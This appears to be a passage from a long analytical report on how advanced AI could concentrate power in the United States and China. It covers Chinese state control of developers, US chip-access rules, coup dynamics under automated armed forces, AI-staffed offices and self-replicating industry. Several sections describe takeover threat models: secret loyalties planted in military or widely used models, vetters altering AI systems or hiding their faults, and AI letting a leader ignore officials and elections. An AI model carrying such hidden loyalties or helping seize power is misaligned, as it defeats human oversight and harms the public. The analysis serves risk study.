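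Model registration affects AI more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators. This gave Chinese officials the power to block a chatbot's release nearly three years before the American government first kept a leading model from the public. But these rules do not cover systems that a company uses only for its own research, and a leader seeking exclusive access would care most about those.

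In October 2026 Beijing moved to control AI exports too. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that China bans or restricts. Under the proposal, companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Officials could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, are both above that size.

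China's proposed AI export restrictions cover models deployed overseas but not access through programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would have to register before exporting, but Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports an exemption for technology already public through open-source release.

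Six days after the draft export rules appeared, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). At least two companies had thus accepted the procedure while the rules were still a draft.

The state also limits AI researchers' travel abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad since early 2026. By September, officials had told some executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. Such limits used to apply mainly to managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. The new limits are not a blanket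 ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect. Since 15 September, a separate regulation has let officials stop anyone they consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security from leaving (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

Travel limits weaken one check on a state takeover, the risk that key researchers will leave. Chinese researchers can still resign or work less hard, but some can no longer easily take their skills abroad.

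The Chinese state seems to have made less military use of its AI developers than the US government has, despite having more formal authority over them. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies to develop technology for the armed forces. Yet the Cairo Review article finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American military and intelligence agencies already use American models. This comparison rests on the public record, and secrecy could explain some of the difference.

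### State money and state computing

DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025 for a cheap and capable model, shows how state money can enter a company without giving the state control. The company had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan (Dina, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, 2026). Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

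虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compiles press reports that Liang holds an 84.29% stake in DeepSeek and controls almost all the votes. The only outside investor with voting rights is a national AI investment fund. It contributed 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total raised, and its votes concern computing power. DeepSeek had not confirmed these terms when the article appeared in July, and reports differ on some of the figures.

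If the terms are roughly right, Liang has more formal control over DeepSeek than Anthropic's founders have over their company, where seven people share a bare majority of the votes. But legal control of a company gives a founder less power in China. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a demand, the company sued and won in one court. A Chinese founder punished for a similar refusal would have to sue in courts that answer to the party.

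State involvement in DeepSeek grew quickly after June. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company records list two state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new investors. DeepSeek had not published the terms by 20 November, so it is unclear whether the new state investors have voting rights.

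Voting control of an AI developer may matter less than control of computing power. The Chinese government is pressing large state companies to build more computing power, and its latest five-year plan provides for a national system to monitor and allocate it. A developer that rents its chips from state companies could keep full voting control and still need officials' goodwill for its next training run.

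### Where the companies act on their own

Several events of 2026 suggest that Chinese AI developers often act before the state intervenes. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of foreign reporting, says that Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion before Beijing made it undo the deal. It also mentions a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If they did, two of China's best-known developers were sending Chinese users' data to an American company before the regulator found out.

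This limits political control. Officials can reverse a sale after it happens because a sale is easy to see, but a secret loyalty in a widely used model would be much harder to find and remove. A Chinese founder who wanted to plant one would benefit from the same delay that let Manus find a foreign buyer, and the state could punish the founder only if somebody discovered it.

DeepSeek also seems independent in that it publishes its models. According to the site that compiled the funding reports, it is the only leading Chinese developer that still publishes all of them, although it keeps some of its optimisation methods private. Liang also seems to have aims of his own. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to building AGI.

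But publishing a model gives away the exclusive access that would make a company leader dangerous. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and rivals can study it for hidden behaviour. Publishing is evidence that the state tolerates some independence, but it is also a reason to rank Chinese founders lower. The proposed export controls could change this if they stopped companies from publishing models above 2 trillion parameters, because China's strongest systems would then stay with the companies and the officials who supervise them.

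Beijing also has practical reasons to leave the companies some freedom, since they need excellent engineers, contact with foreign research and room to experiment. The Cairo Review article expects Beijing to consider harsher measures only in certain circumstances, such as:

- an indispensable developer resisting official guidance
- a serious safety or political incident
- a war or an acute crisis over Taiwan
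- an American breakthrough while China still relied on private companies with different interests from the state's
- Beijing losing control of computing power because companies use data centres abroad

Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and state allocation of chips before any change of ownership.

China's opening stage is therefore best described as company-run and state-supervised. Private leaders choose what to train, as they do in the United States, but they have never been able to openly refuse the government. The claim that they are never the likeliest to concentrate power is right about open conflict, but it could be wrong about a hidden power grab, especially if a company automated its research before officials understood what had changed.

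### What foreign chip controls do to the order

Chinese developers cannot buy the best American chips directly, so some rent computing power in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

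The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 would reach it. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

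Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. It usually releases a major model every six months, but unnamed sources quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say it expects that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The developer Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay the launch into 2027.

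The effect could be smaller than Moonshot estimates, because Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, while the rule allows licences and exempts small customers. American developers had already contributed to Z.AI's delay by trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers (distillation). In late November Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Companies that expect to lose access also have a reason to stress the harm.

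If the rule does work, it would probably strengthen the Chinese state's control over private developers. A company that can't rent chips in Malaysia has to look for them at home, where state companies own much of the computing power and officials can influence who gets it. The rule may make harsher control less likely by reducing Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which is one reason for Beijing to clamp down. But it may also widen the American lead, which would make Beijing more worried about relying on private companies.

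The rule would also delay the stages in which AI replaces soldiers, officials and factory workers, since they need capable models and many chips. The delay would last only until China could make enough good chips itself. After that, foreign governments would have lost their main way to slow the process, and the state would have an industry that depended on it for computing power. The extra years would reduce the risk only if someone used them to build checks on power, and it is hard to see who inside China could do so without the top leader's consent.

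### Who inside the system could gain

Little public evidence shows how AI is shifting power within the Chinese leadership, so any ranking of its members rests mostly on the positions they hold now.

China's top leader ranks first at every stage. Xi Jinping heads the party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. Various ministries and regulators control exports, travel, model registration and state companies, and few people besides him could direct all of them at once. In the table of monthly chances, giving a Chinese leader the state-led rate of 0.06% from the start raises the head of state's overall figure from 4.32% to 5.52%. These figures are invented, but the increase shows the effect of having no period in which the state is weak.

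Far fewer people share control in China than in the United States, so a Chinese leader also has less power left to take. But AI could make that leader's hold on power permanent. A leader who no longer needed commanders, party officials and security staff could survive mistakes that would end a career today, and could choose a successor without their consent.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". They also argue that AI turns capital into labour, which would let a state replace uncooperative officials by buying more chips. Both arguments concern future systems and depend on the AI doing what the leader wants.

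A Chinese party leader would hardly need AI with secret loyalties. Chinese soldiers already swear to follow the party's leadership, so officials could openly build the same loyalty into military AI. But an AI that obeys "the party" needs a rule for whom to obey if the party's leaders disagree, for instance during a succession, and whoever wrote that rule could decide the outcome in advance.

The security services could gain the most here. Someone would have to check the loyalty of AI systems in the army and the ministries, and the security services already do similar checks on people. A security chief who vetted the systems could alter them or hide their faults, much as the director of a merged American project could. The Cairo Review article mentions rumours that Cai Qi, whom it describes as Xi's most trusted lieutenant and security chief, might take part in talks with the United States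 about AI. The rumours are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the leader would want someone close to him to control AI.

Army commanders could gain or lose power from automated weapons, depending on whether they or the top leader directly controlled them. Provincial governments seem the least likely to concentrate power. Cities such as Hangzhou and Shenzhen compete to host AI companies, but the central leadership appoints the senior provincial officials and can replace any who become too ambitious. Founders have their best chance early, if AI takes over research inside a company before the state understands what is happening. Later, they would probably matter as suppliers the leader could not easily do without.

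A leader who replaced generals and officials with AI would still rely on the engineers who maintain the models and chips, at least until AI could do that work too. Travel limits, state investors and state-owned computing power would make those engineers easier to control.

In the table below, the first two rows rest on events up to December 2026 and the last two on arguments and forecasts.

| Stage | United States | China |
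|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers lead | Companies choose what to train and could openly refuse the government. Company leaders rank first. | Companies choose what to train under state supervision. The top leader already ranks first. |
| The state asserts control | Began in earnest in 2026, mainly over releases and military use, and partly contested in court. | There from the start. Travel limits, draft export controls and state investors tightened it in 2026. |
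| Armed forces and offices automate | The head of state gains, but courts, Congress and officials could still object. | The top leader depends less on the army and party. Security chiefs gain if they vet the AI. |
| Industry automates | Power moves towards whoever controls the AI that runs the factories. | A large manufacturing base could bring this stage forward, while chip controls could delay it. |

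## Automated armed forces and government offices

A president or party leader who controls AI developers has powerful tools but still needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems took over much of this work, the outcome would depend on whose orders the systems followed. Claims about automated forces are still arguments and forecasts, but the explanation of why coups succeed is based on historical cases.

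### Why soldiers' expectations decide coups

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 for the book *Seizing Power*. Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as defined in a quotation in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side.

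Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast how a minority can carry out a coup that the majority opposes. An officer may defend a government he dislikes because he expects his colleagues to arrest him otherwise, and they may dislike it too and expect the same of him. Plotters succeed if they instead convince officers that the government has already fallen and that resistance is dangerous. Officers who oppose the coup may then go along with it because they don't know they are the majority.

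The stronger side in a coup can also lose because of what people expect soldiers to do. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts Singh's analysis of the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey and called off the attack on parliament.

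Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Generals have the connections to shape what their colleagues believe.

Orbach, a historian of military revolts, accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered his generals to crush them, and after that nobody important could back them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Japanese case may fit Singh's theory better than Orbach allows, since every officer also learned from the emperor's order what the others would do.

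*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites, in which influence comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and extra people add nothing. In the model, plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk, which would explain why about half of coups succeed even as attempts become rarer. If this is right, AI that improved plotters' chances might lead to more attempts without making each one much more likely to succeed.

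### What changes when machines need no persuading

A robot unit that obeys one person does so regardless of what other units will do. Suppose a country has ten brigades, and each human commander will stand aside if they believe at least three brigades support a coup. A plotter with one brigade has to convince the other commanders, falsely, that two more support the coup, and if the bluff fails, even the first may desert. If three brigades are automated and obey the plotter, the threshold is met from the start. This invented example shows why a partly automated force may be enough for a coup.

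Davidson suggests that even a tenth of the force might suffice if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The danger therefore depends less on how much of an army is automated than on whether one person controls the automated part and whether anyone else is ready to act against it.

The same property could protect a government. Machines that reliably defended the legal order would not join a coup merely because it seemed to be winning, and every officer would know that. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily make coups easier, but it moves the decision from thousands of soldiers on the day of the crisis to the few people who decide beforehand how the machines will behave.

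Machines with a singular loyalty openly serve one leader, and that openness may help the leader. Officers who knew that the machines would obey the president in any dispute would have little reason to object, so the president could gain a great deal of power without ever giving the machines an order.

### Whom a military system should obey

A singular loyalty can arise even if nobody proposes a machine that ignores the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who argues, during a dangerous standoff with a rival, that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. Davidson said on the podcast that, under current American law, it might be entirely legal to program robots simply to follow the president's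 instructions.

Copying the duties of human soldiers would not settle the question, because people disagree about those duties too. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that American law does not let soldiers refuse orders that break certain basic limits on war powers, which in effect extends the president's power beyond them. Carpenter (2025), in *Trump's 'Unlawful Orders' Dispute*, worries instead that if senior officers decide which presidential orders to obey, they may come to substitute their own judgment for that of an elected leader, and the risk of a military coup rises. A Lawfare article also opposes giving officers a veto over policy, but treats an order to launch a coup or shoot peaceful protesters as plainly illegal.

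A military AI that refused only plainly illegal orders would stop an open coup, but it would do much less against a leader who took power in small steps and gave a legal argument for each. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader could use AI to write arguments that military AI would accept.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can recognise unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight leading models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best refused more than 98%. But these were overt requests to chatbots, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that models may refuse less reliably in long exchanges, under deliberate attack or when acting more independently.

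A cautious designer might want machines to stand down whenever the legality of an order is in doubt. This would prevent many mistakes, but it would also produce the passive 90% in Davidson's example. The alternative is machines that act for one side in a constitutional crisis, which would have to be programmed in advance to treat a court, the legislature or the president as having the final word. Few governments would want to write that rule down, and whoever wrote it would have considerable power.

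American policy has so far left open whether military AI systems should refuse unlawful orders. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read strictly, this definition excludes unlawful orders, but the memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful or whether an AI system should ever refuse an order.

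Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but by early December it did not seem to have published a new version. A Senate panel approved more detailed rules in the summer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House version left more to the Pentagon and that it was unclear whether the Senate rules would become law.

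### Head of state, senior officers or supplier

The head of state has the simplest route to concentrating power, because a general who openly demanded machines loyal to himself would reveal a plot. Davidson observes that military coups have been rare in mature democracies, while some elected leaders have removed the limits on their power one by one, as in Venezuela and more recently Hungary. An American president who tried this today would get little help from the armed forces, whose members strongly oppose breaking the law, but automated forces could remove that obstacle.

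Senior officers would lose the advantage that Singh found in high rank, because reputation and connections do not influence machines. But they would keep day-to-day control, which may soon be more concentrated. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. Hegseth said the command would have "service-like authorities" and that he wants to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officer in charge might therefore influence both what the machines are built to do and how the military uses them.

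Creating the Autonomous Warfare Command requires legislation. But in an internal memo of 30 November, the project's leaders wrote that the defense secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not act (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in some form by 1 October.

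The president could dismiss such a commander, but whether that worked would depend on whether the machines stopped accepting the commander's orders at once, and on who could make them do so. In the table of invented monthly chances, the commander of automated forces had a slightly higher chance than the head of state in the automated stage. The reverse is probably more realistic for a country with firm civilian control over its generals.

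The supplier's position depends on how visible its power is. A company that can switch off a military's AI could stop a coup, but it could also paralyse the country's defence or threaten to do so as a bargaining tactic. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable such a system or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues for the same division of power, with the government able to freeze an approved version and keep using it if its relationship with the supplier breaks down.

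These terms would end the kind of open leverage that the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. A supplier could still use a secret loyalty, since it would not need permission to do so. The memorandum's preference for several suppliers would help, because one company could then compromise only part of the force. But suppliers also help decide what the military will want. Vincent reports that the leaders of Project Meridian, a new Pentagon effort to plan for future warfare, include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril.

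If several companies supply the military and its leaders are careful, the head of state is the most likely of the three to concentrate power. If one company's model runs most of the systems and nobody outside the company can check it properly, that company may rank higher.

### How far armies have automated

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but as of 2025 most still had human pilots. Jamming gives both sides a reason to automate, because a drone that loses its radio link can finish its flight only if software guides it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American forces must assume autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). A month later Hegseth asked for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B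 for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

China's armed forces have a similar ambition, which they call "intelligentised" warfare. In September 2025 they paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing. There is little public evidence of how much such machines can do without people, and the parade added little to it.

AI already helps choose military targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, describes a revised Pentagon targeting doctrine under which humans initiate action for now, but AI might later do so under human control. It also says that American planners reportedly used a Claude-based system to select targets in Iran. Sputnik is a weak source, but its description fits the direction of American policy.

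A human who formally makes a decision may have little control over it. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI's recommendation and cannot fully audit it. In that situation, whoever built or configured the AI has already influenced the decision.

General-purpose models are also entering military offices. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified Pentagon networks.

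Fully autonomous units are still far off. The Pentagon distinguishes weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen, weapons that choose their own targets while a person can stop them, and weapons that need no further human involvement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people in the debate cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Even a weapon in the Pentagon's last group is only one machine, while a unit that could replace soldiers would also have to move, resupply, repair itself and deal with surprises for weeks.

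One of the new American command's first tasks is to have the armed services create career fields for robotics, so in the near term automation still requires recruiting and training human specialists, who could refuse an order.

### Slow armies and wartime pressure

Armies have good reasons to keep humans in charge, and many would probably resist automation that makes coups easy. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) says Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern military staff. Failures also make commanders wary. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, reports that the military effectively took the Patriot offline after the second incident, even though humans had been involved in both decisions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says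 both AI enthusiasts and sceptics want humans to control weapons and command systems.

War, however, may not leave time for caution. The Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that in conflicts after 2030, any military that requires human involvement in decisions, or even human supervision, will lose. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI systems doing research to speed up weapons development so much that each side fears falling behind, while warnings about coups seem theoretical. The White House memorandum already directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

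The Small Wars Journal's prediction is an opinion and may be too strong. Speed matters most in air defence and drone combat, and much less when troops guard a ministry or control a crowd. A government could automate the front line and still keep human soldiers for duties at home. Peacetime caution suggests that automation will start slowly, but it is weak evidence that armies would stay cautious after a serious defeat or during a long war.

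Wartime pressure can also change the chain of command without anyone abolishing it. Breaking Defense proposes building a commander's intentions into the algorithm beforehand, because stopping to ask for permission slows the AI and leaves the human with only a few options. This may well give commanders more influence than a rushed approval would. But an order written months in advance is hard for anyone else to question when it is carried out, and soldiers would no longer be there to notice that circumstances had changed.

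### Officials who cannot refuse

A coup leader also has to govern afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because much of society was unhappy with its rule and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, so a government that had lost almost all its support might still run the country.

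An elected leader could automate government offices before breaking any law. Davidson and colleagues describe a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch, tells it to prioritise presidential directives and allows only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the changes. Resignations embarrassed President Nixon in 1973, but here each one would make the president's task easier by opening a post for another AI system.

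The need for human staff has protected the public, for example from mass surveillance. To read 2,000 words a day from each of 100 million people, a government would need about 1.7 million people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, more than all the active-duty members of the US armed forces. An AI model priced at 10 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), as some cheap models were by 2025, could read it all for about $27,000 a day. Collecting the messages and following up on them would cost much more, and in many countries would be illegal. But the government would no longer need 1.7 million people willing to read their neighbours' messages and keep quiet about it.

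American rules forbid using AI for unlawful surveillance, and the White House memorandum repeats this ban. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties "lip service". The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting those liberties, so the protection depends heavily on people the president can usually replace.

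Office automation is at an early stage. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to help manage how it classifies sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department reasonably wants to fix slow and outdated procedures. But classification also determines what Congress, courts and journalists can find out, so a leader who controlled the AI's instructions could hide misconduct without asking a human official to do it.

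### Whether a state funded by AI still needs its citizens

Even a ruler with obedient soldiers and officials needs revenue. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* compares a state that lives on AI to one that lives on oil. States that depend on a natural resource can collect money without a productive population, and ordinary people in them often fare worse than those in countries with more varied economies. AI revenue could similarly weaken a government's incentive to look after its citizens. Citizens would also lose a bargaining tool, since the ruler would no longer lose much if they stopped working or withheld taxes.

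In fiscal year 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. These shares would have to change a great deal before the government could ignore its taxpayers.

The oil comparison has exceptions. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. A democracy that came to depend on AI revenue would still have elections, which give leaders a reason to care about people who pay no tax. The resource curse would be most dangerous alongside obedient officials and automated forces, which could let a leader ignore an election result.

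The money from AI would benefit whoever collects it. Oil states usually control their oil, but in the United States private companies own the leading AI. If the government got most of its income from taxing a few of them, it would need their goodwill, as the fictional council did in the Apex scenario, so the companies' leaders might gain more than the president. In China, state firms own much of the computing power, so the money would strengthen the party leadership.

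The government's income would still depend on the people who build and repair data centres, power plants and weapons. Until machines could do that work too, a strike by a fairly small number of these workers could threaten the government's revenue and its automated army.

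## Robots and factories as a condition for lasting dominance

A strike by the people who maintain power plants and weapons would stop mattering once machines could do their work. AI in a data centre can't lay cables or assemble drones, however capable it is. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that once AGI exists in data centres, a lack of robot bodies and infrastructure will be the main limit on its influence. If so, anyone seeking lasting dominance would need to automate physical work, and the first to do that may not be whoever built the best AI. Estimates of how long this would take come from simple economic models. The robot figures for 2025 and 2026 are counts, though rough ones for humanoids.

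### From AI supervisors to factories that copy themselves

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide it into three phases. They expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to move more slowly than that speed-up. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions.

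At first, AI would direct human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice as it happens, while other AI systems improved the factory's processes. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

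Even without robots, AI could make a country much richer and better armed. But people would still do the physical work and could refuse, so this phase would probably increase a state's power over other states more than a leader's power over the state.

Robots would then replace the workers. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, a network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until the whole network could reproduce without people. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly such a network could double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it:

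- **Factories.** In 2022, American manufacturing added about half as much value as its buildings and machines were worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
- **Humanoid robots.** A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and matches the best workers might do $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would mean putting up new factories in weeks. Allowing for this, and for savings on human planners and managers, brings the estimate to about a year.

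The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubles once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years.

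In the last and by far the most speculative phase, tiny machines would build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of these machines could double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in about a day in ideal conditions and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can reproduce that fast, but not that anyone could design machines that do so and also make steel and computer chips.

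### A second estimate, and what could slow it

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

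Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots supplied all the labour and most output went into building more industry. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double in size every 20 months.

The two estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method, and both estimates rely on American production data.

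Binder also models the early period, when growth would be much slower. If AGI arrived tomorrow, investors would compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, and total economic output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Raw materials would probably not stop the process, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Binder also doesn't think that a few tasks only humans can do would matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

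Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth, but a single missing product could be a more serious obstacle. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country cut off from them would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

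### How quickly one actor could outgrow the rest

Suppose an actor produces 10% of the world's output, and its output doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by about 1.94 (2 divided by 1.03) each year. The actor produces a quarter of world output when the ratio reaches 1 to 3, a threefold rise that takes about 1.7 years. It produces half when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, a ninefold rise that takes about 3.3 years. The growth rates in the table are assumptions.

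| Actor's growth | Growth of the rest | Time to reach a quarter | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3% a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every 20 months | 3% a year | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 30% a year | 3% a year | 4.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Doubles every year | 50% a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The table assumes that fast growth starts immediately. If the actor's output instead followed Binder's path for electricity, doubling in four years, then in two, then every year, it would take about seven and a half years to reach half of world output.

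In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain decisive power this way without attacking anyone. He assumes that AI turns output into more labour, which produces more output. An economy twice as large would then grow at twice the percentage rate, so an early lead would keep widening. Under ordinary growth, two economies that expand at the same rate keep the same relative size.

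Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could band together and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leading country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

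The 3.3 years in the worked example therefore matter more than the 1.7. An actor with half of world output could threaten to stop trading and expect to win, even if a sudden break temporarily cut everyone's output to a third.

Davidson is least sure how much the rest of the world would copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy a robot and take it apart. In the last row of the table, the rest of the world copies enough to grow by 50% a year, which more than doubles the time the leader needs. If others also doubled every year, the leader's share would stay at 10%.

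Stopping a country's technology from spreading abroad would take a large government effort, since its own companies would want to sell their best products there. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks would stop once AI did all the secret work, because no human would know anything worth leaking. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and faced no attack or very strong trade embargo. But having AI do the secret work would only protect ideas, and customers could still take apart the machines to learn how they work.

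### Robots at the end of 2026

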